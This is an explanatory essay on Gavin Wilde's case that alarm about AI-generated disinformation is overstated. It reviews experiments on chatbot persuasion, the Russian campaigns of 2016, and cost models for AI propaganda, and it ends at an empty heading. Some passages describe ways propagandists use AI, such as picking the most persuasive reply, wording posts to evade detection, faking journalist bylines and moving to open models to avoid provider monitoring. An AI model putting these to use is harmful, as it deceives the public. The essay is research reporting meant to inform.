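# Gavin Wilde's argument that fears of AI-generated disinformation are overstated

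## What Wilde claims, and why he thinks alarm does harm

Gavin Wilde, an American specialist on Russia and information warfare, argues that foreign propaganda influences people much less than officials in Washington suppose, and that fear of it does its own damage. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) to which he contributed recalls widespread fears in 2024, when much of the world voted, about how generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request) would affect elections. Wilde gives reasons to doubt the worst of those fears, though most of his writing is about propaganda in general and only some is about AI.

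Wilde spent nearly fifteen years in US intelligence as a linguist, analyst and senior leader, according to *Gavin Wilde*, his profile at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He took part in the formal US assessment of Russia's influence campaigns in 2016 and 2020, according to the description of *Responding Effectively to Foreign Propaganda with Gavin Wilde* (2024), an interview on the Cyber Focus podcast. In 2018 and 2019 he was the National Security Council's director for Russia, Baltic and Caucasus affairs, a job that included election security. He was then a fellow at Carnegie for several years.

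Some terms need defining because people often use them interchangeably. An influence operation is an organised attempt, often covert and often by a state, to shape opinion or behaviour in a target population. Propaganda is a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour towards the propagandist's ends, and it need not be false. Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is false material that people pass on without that intent. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that passes for a genuine recording.

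Wilde makes his argument in three texts, which differ a good deal in how much they say about AI. The longest, *From Panic to Policy*, appeared in the *Texas National Security Review* in March 2024. It covers a century of American anxiety about propaganda and has one sentence on AI, in which Wilde writes that AI "threatens to open the floodgates" of deepfakes, and that hypervigilance in response will probably not work and will take up a lot of attention. *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat*, a May 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, does not mention AI. Wilde wrote it with Olga Belogolova, who formerly led Meta's policy on influence operations, Lee Foster, a former head of influence-operations analysis at the security company Mandiant, and Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University. Only *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), a Carnegie paper, is about deepfakes, and in it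 Wilde looks to institutions for the remedy. He discussed that paper in a Lawfare podcast, Sherman, Wilde and Patja's *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (2025).

### The argument, premise by premise

Together, these texts support an argument with four premises and a conclusion. Wilde never lists them, and he states some more forcefully than others.

1. **Exposure to a message seldom changes what people believe or how they vote.** Wilde states this himself, and cautiously: direct causal links between propaganda and belief "remain speculative, at best".
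2. **People choose the material that suits them.** Wilde states this too, leaning on others. He cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who holds that audiences ignore most attempts to sway them, and the philosopher Dan Williams, who describes a "marketplace of rationalizations" where people shop for reasons to believe what they already prefer. This existing appetite is audience demand.
3. **Attention is scarce, and therefore so is reach.** Wilde writes that the internet replaced a scarcity of information with a scarcity of attention, and that even the best-resourced operators work under "heavy constraints". The sharper point about AI comes from allied writers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, argue that generative AI lowers the propagandist's costs without adding new capabilities.
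4. **Institutions can check fakes.** This is the "institutional backstop" of Wilde's 2025 paper: courts, newsrooms, archives and professional norms can vouch for evidence when a recording alone cannot.
5. **So cheaper and better fakes change little.** Here Wilde is least explicit. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, say it outright: the influence of generative AI on election outcomes "has been overestimated".

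The 2024 sentence about hypervigilance doesn't establish that conclusion, because it concerns the response to deepfakes. A person could accept it and still believe that deepfakes will do great harm. The conclusion also depends on AI not undermining the premises. A model that argues better than any human propagandist would weaken the first premise, and software that finds and holds an audience on its own would weaken the third.

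Wilde also makes an argument that does not depend on any single study. Scholars have disputed the effects of media for a hundred years without settling the matter, and he argues that if researchers cannot work out how media change people, foreign intelligence services probably cannot either. The argument is clever but not conclusive, because a propagandist can try a hundred messages and keep the one that spreads without knowing why it did. Wilde would presumably respond with his point about online advertising, an industry that has far more data than any spy agency but where the science of what adverts achieve is also unsettled.

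Wilde accepts that Russian and Chinese intelligence services want to sway the American public covertly, which he says "is not in doubt", and that the methods of online propagandists are well documented. He also accepts historical case studies in which covertly spreading scandal or disinformation about a candidate, alongside threats, promises and campaign money, may have had a statistically significant effect on election results. He allows that today's disorienting flow of information may undermine the trust democracy needs, but he resists going from there to blaming foreign actors. The *Foreign Affairs* essay likewise calls disrupting foreign propaganda "important work", and all its co-authors have done some of it.

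### How exaggeration helps the propagandist

Following the intelligence scholar Rory Cormac and his colleagues, Wilde argues that a covert operation succeeds when prominent observers judge it to have met its goals. An official who assumes that Russian propaganda works therefore helps it succeed. The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that overstating propaganda's influence spreads the original falsehood further, as well as the more corrosive story that foreigners control American politicians and voters cannot think for themselves. It gives examples from both parties. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Russian propaganda had "infected a good chunk of my party's base". Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker, described calls for a ceasefire in Gaza as "Mr. Putin's message".

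In *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts* (2024), the editor Justin Hendrix's interview with Belogolova, Rid and Wilde, Belogolova described a case in which propagandists exaggerated their own power. Just before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" under indictment for its interference in 2016, put up a website. The agency didn't try to hide its involvement. The web address contained its initials, and the registration details led to one of the indicted companies. On the site, the agency told American citizens in capital letters that they were powerless to stop it. Belogolova grants that nobody can be sure what the agency intended, but she reads the site as a taunt that played on Americans' exaggerated view of the threat. She adds that by 2020 many Americans did distrust their elections. That distrust is weak evidence that alarm does harm,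 since Wilde himself names domestic politicians and media figures among the biggest spreaders of disinformation about later votes.

The essay's main example is a false story about Ukrainian yachts, which the Russians picked up from Americans and presented as reporting. In late 2023 the Strategic Culture Foundation, a front for Russian intelligence already under US sanctions, published an article alleging that advisers to President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to it on X, and two weeks later J. D. Vance, then a senator for Ohio, repeated the claim on a podcast. One journalist pressed Rid to agree that this was a clear Russian success. But Vance had told a Florida audience in July 2023, five months before the article, that he did not want to pay for "another yacht" for Zelensky. Rid searched X for posts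 from before the Russian article and found the rumour within two minutes.

This corrects the record on who was copying whom, but it does not show that the Russian version had no effect. The front turned a loose rumour into an article that gave a price and had a link, which a member of Congress then shared. Anyone who worries about influence operations could fairly reply that this is what such operations are for. A narrower form of the co-authors' point still holds. The appetite for the story existed before the Russian version, so a headline about Republicans "parroting" Moscow gets the sequence backwards.

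Wilde emphasizes how alarm affects the people who govern. In the interview with Hendrix, he said that careless work on disinformation leads them to lose faith in Americans, reversing analysts' frequent warning that propagandists want Americans to lose faith in their leaders. Leaders come to see citizens as "empty vessels" into which anyone with a few fake accounts can pour a belief. This is the direct-effects model, also called the hypodermic needle or magic bullet, in which media messages act on audiences powerfully and uniformly. Wilde traces it to the years between the world wars, when the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could master public affairs, and the public-relations pioneer Edward Bernays concluded that government had a duty to lead them to the right views. Wilde sees the same temptation in the campaign to ban TikTok, and in the fake social media profiles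 that US Central Command reportedly ran to boost its own messages, which resembled the Russian conduct that had outraged Washington in 2016. Blaming Moscow also lets politicians dismiss opposition to Ukraine aid as a Russian product instead of making the case for the aid.

### What experiments find about alarm

Wilde cites Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024) to support his claim that alarm also harms the public. They ran a preregistered experiment on 1,790 Americans in May 2022. One group read an article, written like ordinary journalism, that stressed the dangers of disinformation. A second group read a balanced article that described the same studies and added others on how few people false stories reach. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives each group's difference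 from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing disinformation as a problem | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
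| Accepting election results | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |
| Support for open debate | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) | +0.01 (−0.18 to 0.20) |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.09) | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |

The balanced article had the largest effect. People already rated the problem 5.6 out of 7 before reading anything, so there was much more room for context to lower their concern than for alarm to raise it. The harms are much smaller, about a fifth of a point each, and both intervals only just exclude zero. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call for more tests of the result on satisfaction. They also expect such effects to build up, since real audiences see warnings every week, but an experiment with a single reading cannot show that.

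Later findings are mixed. Northwestern University's *New research shows perceptions of online misinformation may undermine satisfaction with democracy* describes an experiment during the 2022 midterms in which messages about misinformation lowered satisfaction with democracy whether they presented it as highly influential or as fairly rare. If that holds, Wilde's sort of reassurance may do some of the harm he attributes to alarm. In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested about 2,300 people in Austria and about the same number in the Czech Republic. In their preliminary results, alarmist messages increased polarisation compared with calmer ones, but no message had a significant effect on satisfaction with democracy. There is decent evidence that alarm does some harm, but the evidence that it erodes faith in democracy, the harm Wilde cares about most, is thin and inconsistent.

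In experiments described in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns reported feeling less personal control, and more of them supported a complete stop to AI development and use. Whether that increased support counts as a harm depends on one's view of AI development.

### False accusations

Elise Thomas, an analyst who investigates influence operations, describes another harm in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (2024). On 19 August 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted oddly similar messages supporting Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister who was suing a former staff member for defamation. Hardly anyone saw the posts until real users shared screenshots of them, with comments speculating that Reynolds had paid for an AI bot campaign. The screenshots reached hundreds of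 thousands of people. A small left-wing outlet offered $5,000 for proof of who was behind the posts. By the next day the story was national news, with reports suggesting that a "foreign actor" was involved. Reynolds had to deny any involvement, and her lawyer told the court that a foreign state might be targeting her.

Thomas looked at the accounts and found no evidence that a foreign state ran them or that there was a campaign about Reynolds. They also commented on Canadian party politics and Los Angeles municipal affairs, taking both sides of most questions, and whoever ran them apparently generated the comments by feeding news stories into a language model. Her best guess is that somebody was building the accounts up to sell as fake followers. She expects more such episodes because AI will make real operations harder to identify and trace, people who are unsure fall back on what they already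 suspect, and journalists have no financial incentive to report that there is no story.

The evidence is one case and a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. The case supports Wilde's claim that alarm does harm, but it is also awkward for him because it started with crude, nearly free AI text that fooled nobody and still ended up in court. Cheap content did have an effect here, through the people who were watching for it.

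### Playing it down

The co-authors accept that complacency, like exaggeration, might help adversaries, and they include this point in their essay's subtitle. Rid says Washington almost entirely ignored Russian interference before November 2016 and was overstating it by late 2017. He told Hendrix that the public is easier to influence when it is unaware of interference or sees Moscow behind everything, and that the only defence is to follow the evidence. Hendrix asked how this differs from the view of Elon Musk and other critics who regard talk of disinformation as a vehicle for liberal intervention. Belogolova answered that research on influence operations is valuable, that the attacks on researchers are dangerous, and that she and her co-authors want more rigour from the field. Wilde answered more sharply that researchers who referee political speech around an election become players on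 the field and should expect to be treated as such.

The co-authors recommend that investigators ask, before exposing an operation, whether they have hard evidence they can share and whether exposure will revive a dying story. Belogolova recalled that Meta tried to make its regular reports on such operations boring, and sometimes said plainly that the operators were bad at their jobs. Rid would leave some operations alone, since "sunlight is actually not the best disinfectant". Wilde similarly suggests "more deliberate ignoring" of online propaganda in his solo article.

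They also differ over where the advice applies. Asked whether any country worries too little, Wilde said even people living under state-run media see through more lies than outsiders assume. Belogolova named Hungary, Myanmar and the Philippines, where governments or parties have aimed campaigns at their own citizens. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch restrict their argument to Western democracies and explicitly exclude Myanmar, the Philippines, Taiwan and Ukraine.

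The reply to the objection is sensible, but it has a gap, because a rule of proportionate warning needs some estimate of how much propaganda achieves. The *Foreign Affairs* essay states without qualification that foreign disinformation does not influence a significant share of Americans. But two months earlier, writing alone, Wilde had said that there was no consensus in the literature on whether foreign propaganda works.

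## Whether propaganda changes minds, and whether AI persuades better

Wilde recounts the history of research on media effects to explain the lack of consensus, then cites several recent studies that found no effect. His article predates the large experiments on persuasion by chatbots.

### The direct-effects model and its return

Wilde begins with the First World War. Lippmann and several of his contemporaries had worked to rally Americans behind it, and their early writing rested on the direct-effects model. The communications theorist Harold Lasswell even proposed that officials protect democracy by systematically manipulating their own citizens. The philosopher John Dewey, Lippmann's opponent, held that people learn things by dealing with one another, which leaves less room for a message to work on an isolated mind.

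The sociologist Joseph Klapper later argued that media have little direct influence and mostly reinforce the attitudes people already hold. In the decades after television arrived, scholars gradually stopped looking for a uniform response to a given message and turned to subtler effects: agenda-setting (coverage influences which issues people think about), priming (coverage influences the standards they judge politicians by) and framing (how a journalist presents a story influences how people understand it).

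Digital data revived the older idea. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, harvested data from millions of Facebook users and sold it to political campaigns, and in 2023 members of Congress raised similar fears about TikTok. As Wilde reconstructs the reasoning, platforms record behaviour nobody could observe before and automation removes human bias, so whoever holds the data can predict and steer people. He objects that somebody still has to decide what counts as data, that no community untouched by media exists to serve as a control group, and that any large database contains chance patterns. People also use media as much to express an identity as to form one, so their clicks are weak evidence of what changed them.

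This history is a reason to doubt the latest alarm, but it can't show that the alarm is wrong. The later research also rejected one kind of effect only to propose others. A propagandist who gets a country arguing about a candidate's stolen emails has achieved something even if nobody changes their mind about any policy. Wilde partly allows for this when he writes that any effects of propaganda are more likely to be "indirect and emergent" than direct.

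### Steering without understanding

Even if foreign intelligence services understand media influence no better than researchers do, as Wilde infers, they might still find effective messages by trial and error. To do that, they need a way to measure whether the messages changed people's beliefs.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much feedback from past conversations could make a chatbot more persuasive. They recorded how far people's opinions moved in 56,283 political conversations with a chatbot, and trained a second model on those records to predict which replies would persuade best. At each turn the chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, without anyone needing to know why it worked. For two Llama models, which anyone can download, this added 2.3 percentage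 points to the shift in opinion. The smaller of the two became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. For the commercial models, the method added only about 0.6 points.

It is therefore possible to steer people's beliefs without understanding how those beliefs change, at least for someone who can ask thousands of people what they believe before and after trying to persuade them. People running a covert operation usually see likes, shares and follower counts, which are poor evidence of belief. Wilde's inference is reasonable for operators in that position, but much weaker for those who can run their own experiments.

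### The 2016 and 2020 elections

Wilde's main evidence about a real operation concerns the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) used a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users from April 2016 to the eve of the election, with a follow-up on how they voted. They also collected 1.2 billion posts over eight months from every account these people followed, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as part of the Russian campaign.

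One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian posts, and ten per cent accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, but the median respondent's timeline contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the Russians mostly reached people who already favoured Trump.

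Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views early in the campaign and at its end. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in positions on issues, perceived polarisation or voting. They estimated a fall of 0.18 points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The top of that interval is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. But Clinton would also have needed to win states where his margin was larger, and only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter.

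The null result on issues does not rule out small effects. Statistical tests excluded relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 measures. Field experiments on targeted issue advertisements find effects of about 0.01, so a campaign many times more effective than ordinary advertising could have gone undetected. The data are also observational, cover one platform, and record what appeared in a timeline, whether or not anyone read it. They do not cover the hacking and leaking of opponents' material. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked, which is close to Wilde's complaint about alarm.

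Wilde also cites the first results of a research project on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, published in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Researchers working with the platforms' owner, Meta, changed what consenting users saw, for instance by putting posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts or reducing material from like-minded sources. These changes did not significantly alter people's attitudes or how polarised they were. Because users were randomly assigned, this is better evidence about cause than the Twitter study. However, the experiments tested feed design over a few months, so they can't show what a covert campaign does or what years of social media had already done.

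### What audiences want

Audience demand may explain such null results. Mercier thinks people ignore most attempts to sway them, and that failing to accept the truth is a bigger problem for humanity than believing falsehoods. Williams describes a "marketplace of rationalizations" in which people and organisations compete for money, attention and status by supplying the justifications that others want. A false story can then find a large audience because people already wanted its conclusion. Readers surveyed about it would say they believe it, even if it changed nobody's mind.

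In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) apply this to three fears about generative AI. The first is that it will increase the quantity of misinformation. They argue that this would matter only if people wanted more misinformation than they could find, but it is already abundant and free, and the average internet user consumes very little. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. The second fear is that AI will make misinformation better. They reply that it would still miss most people, who get their news from a few mainstream outlets, and that AI can improve reliable journalism too. Because reliable material is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance towards misinformation. The third fear is that AI will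 personalise misinformation. They note that tailored political messages have small effects that vary with context, and that language models have little information about the individuals they write for.

In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that chatbots could befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative." Later experiments have made the persuasion part of that scenario much more credible.

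### Replies from misinformation researchers

In January 2024, Zarine Kharazian and colleagues at the University of Washington replied to the sceptics that some criticism of misinformation research misrepresents the field. The complaint is fair when critics assume that researchers still hold the direct-effects model, in which propaganda directly changes what a passive audience believes. By Wilde's own account, scholars abandoned that model decades ago, and Kate Starbird, also at Washington, has described influence operations as collaborative work in which ordinary users take part. Wilde cites both Starbird's work and the reply, which he uses as evidence that scholars disagree about foreign propaganda. His article is defensible because its main target is officials, some of whom do talk as though voters believe whatever they are told, but that defence doesn't cover sceptics who treat a refutation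 of the direct-effects model as a refutation of the field.

Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that misinformation threatens democracy more than people might think. They point out that many people still reject well-established facts, such as the absence of widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Sceptics answer that false messages may not have caused the belief in fraud, because people who already distrusted the result had a motive to seek such messages out. The example is also weak evidence against foreign propaganda, since much of the disinformation about the vote was domestic. Even if those messages did change minds, and misinformation is therefore dangerous, Wilde could still be right that foreign propaganda is a minor part of it.

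### From articles to conversations

Early experiments on AI and propaganda used written articles. In *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Stanford HAI, 2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write others making the same points. The 8,221 American respondents rated four of the articles' claims without reading anything, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and did as well or better when people edited the prompts and selected the best output. So even a primitive model could write persuasive propaganda. The result is weaker evidence about propaganda outside an experiment, because everyone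 read the articles on request.

Conversation persuaded people more than static messages did in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025 and which involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A chat with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. An earlier experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and no clear gain from interaction or tailoring. The later experiments also found little gain from tailoring, as giving the chatbot information about the participant added less than half a point.

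Chatbots were most persuasive when the researchers told them to argue with facts and evidence, but they were also less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. A propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy would still have no reason to avoid these methods.

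Also in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 vote, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

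### Chatbots against expert humans

The hardest test so far compared chatbots with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far opinions shifted on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted about something non-political.

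| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

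The chatbots' advantage came largely from how much text they could produce. When the researchers limited them to a debater's message length and typing speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across people and chatbots, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims participants heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other party had made things up.

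Most of a chatbot's persuasive effect fades with time. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Even so, Wilde's first premise, that exposure seldom changes what people believe, now needs narrowing. It remains plausible for posts people scroll past, but a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot does change opinions, and a little of the change lasts for months. Researchers have not yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

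Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 participants in total. In the second, the chatbots raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won most signatures, and the gains in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This complicates the argument from audience demand, because propaganda that reaches only sympathisers, as the Russian posts mostly did in 2016, might still get people to act without changing their opinions.

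### What a survey leaves out

The participants in these experiments had agreed, usually for pay, to give a chatbot their attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist John Zaller in noting that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. A survey experiment ensures that participants receive the message and measures whether they accept it. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the experiment that included a follow-up, more than half of the effect remained after five weeks. They concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracy, mainly because campaigns would struggle to get enough voters to talk to them. The finding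 that chatbots only match advertisements is now out of date, because the seven newer models covered in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

Experiments that force exposure are good evidence of what happens once somebody reads and replies, but they don't reliably show how many people would do so, and they leave out the competing messages that real voters hear. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), whereas a covert operator would hide this. Disclosure may matter less than expected, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot did equally well whether it called itself a human or an AI. Suspicion of the chatbot's motives may matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*,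 people who thought a chatbot was politically biased were harder to persuade, so a chatbot that users knew to be Russian would be at a disadvantage.

People seem willing to have such conversations without much pressure. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still receive full payment, but they stayed for seven on average. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public.

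Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) remain sceptical. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, they expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durable change in opinion at scale will stay difficult. They see a greater danger in governments that control AI development and could build their preferred narratives into the models. Users would bring their own questions to the chatbot, so such a government would not have to seek out an audience.

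## Whether cheaper content gives propagandists more reach

Generative AI has made posts very cheap to produce, but most propagandists still have to get them in front of the intended readers. Sceptics think this limits what AI can do for propagandists. The dispute is over how much AI helps with distribution.

Wilde argues that attention is scarce, that even well-resourced operators face heavy constraints, and that people can still absorb only so much communication, however much material is online. He complains that observers confuse the volume of foreign attempts with their consequences. He mentions the US military's own propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars and had mixed success. Narayanan and Kapoor make a further sceptical argument that Wilde doesn't. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they write that "the bottleneck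 has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it" and that AI hasn't changed this. They conclude that watermarks and detectors for AI content solve a non-problem, and they would rather strengthen existing defences such as fact-checking.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows what the bottleneck claim depends on. Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts and each reaches a different 200 people, or 200,000 in all. If one per cent of them (2,000 people) are open to the message, and one per cent of those change their view, the operation persuades 20 people.

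| Illustrative case | Posts | Readers per post | Open to the message | Of those, persuaded | People who change their view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original operation | 1,000 | 200 | 1% | 1% | 20 |
| Tenfold output, total attention fixed | 10,000 | 20 | 1% | 1% | 20 |
| Tenfold output, reach per post holds | 10,000 | 200 | 1% | 1% | 200 |
| Original output, persuasion tripled | 1,000 | 200 | 1% | 3% | 60 |

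If an operation can never reach more than 200,000 readers, publishing ten times as many posts only spreads the same audience across more posts, and the bottleneck argument holds completely. The argument fails if every new post finds 200 new readers. Real operations presumably fall somewhere in between, so the reach gained from cheaper content depends on how quickly readership per post drops as output grows.

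The argument also doesn't apply to the last case, where the operation publishes nothing extra but persuades more of its readers. Tripling the persuasion rate would win over as many people as publishing ten times as many posts if readership per post fell from 200 to 60. The chatbot experiments therefore matter even if distribution is as hard as ever.

The example counts each reader once, so it leaves out the effect of repetition. Ten posts from ten apparently unconnected people may affect a reader more than one post does.

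### What cheaper writing saves

In 2023 some AI researchers doubted that language models would save propagandists money. Micah Musser, of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, tested this with a cost model. He compared paying people to write posts with paying them to check a language model's posts and throw away the bad ones. If running the language model costs almost nothing, the share of usable posts needed to break even depends on how much faster checking is than writing. If a worker can check four posts in the time it takes to write one, the propagandist breaks even when a quarter of the language model's posts are usable. Musser drew wages, writing speeds and other inputs at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times, and the average break-even point was also about 25%.

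At 75% reliability, a campaign of ten million tweets would save more than $3 million, or about 30 cents a tweet. Those savings could disappear if the company providing the model had a 10% chance of detecting misuse with each post, and each detection added an hour to the propagandist's work. Musser thought that level of detection would be extremely hard to achieve. Even a 1% chance might lead propagandists to switch to open models they could run themselves. Models have improved so much since then that the 25% threshold is mainly of historical interest.

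Musser's model covers the cost of writing posts but not whether anyone reads them or changes their mind. Operators can still increase their reach if they spend the savings on advertisements, established accounts or influencers. How much they can buy depends on how much of the budget went on writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes sales pitches by someone working for Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The services included paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify posts. Proposals for Africa added local agents and large events, and the most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. Writing is presumably a small part of such a budget, so making it free would not pay for much more distribution.

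### Where volume or quality buys reach

Wilde supports his one sentence on AI by citing *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). In that paper, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected AI to cut the costs of influence operations and also to change their actors, behaviours and content, a common three-part division. They expected cheaper text to attract more actors, including firms that run operations for hire. It would also make it affordable to test messages widely and to talk to targets one at a time through chatbots. The content would improve most for operators who know little of the target's language or culture, and it would be harder to detect.

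Detection limits reach because platforms remove the accounts they catch. Platforms could spot older bot networks by their identical posts, but a language model can word every post differently. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has eroded many of the old advantages in detection. Platforms still have other clues. In one Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, the operators recorded losing almost 200 accounts within days.

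The bottleneck claim also fits social media feeds better than officials' inboxes. In a field experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics and equally often on others. A medical student also submitted comments written by GPT-2, an even older model, to Idaho's public consultation on Medicaid, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. No algorithm ranks these messages, so sending more of them does increase reach, at least until the office stops reading carefully.

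Better writing can also get propaganda into newspapers. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, placed articles by invented journalists in sympathetic publications. It was exposed after the invented journalists began to plagiarise one another and an editor investigated. A language model removes the need to plagiarise. In 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, whose articles appeared on African news sites, many of them under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed, and a photograph of him matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. The user had little success on social media, but the articles got past editors, which gave the user access to those sites' readers. This is good evidence that production and distribution are not wholly separate, although OpenAI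 gives no figures for how many people read the articles.

Editors can also refuse to cover propagandists' material. In the interview with Hendrix, Belogolova recalled a Stanford study of the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked in 2016. The leaks drew little attention on social media until journalists reported on them. When hackers leaked material from Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign in 2017, a media blackout was in force, and the coverage that followed was about who had done the hacking.

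Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher and one of Goldstein's co-authors, stresses that audiences also spread propaganda. People need not believe a post to share it, and may do so to show loyalty or annoy their opponents. This fits Wilde's point about media and identity, but it weakens the inference that propaganda has failed if it changes no minds. A reader who already agreed would count as unpersuaded in the worked example, but may still bring in hundreds of new readers.

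### Profiles, personas and swarms

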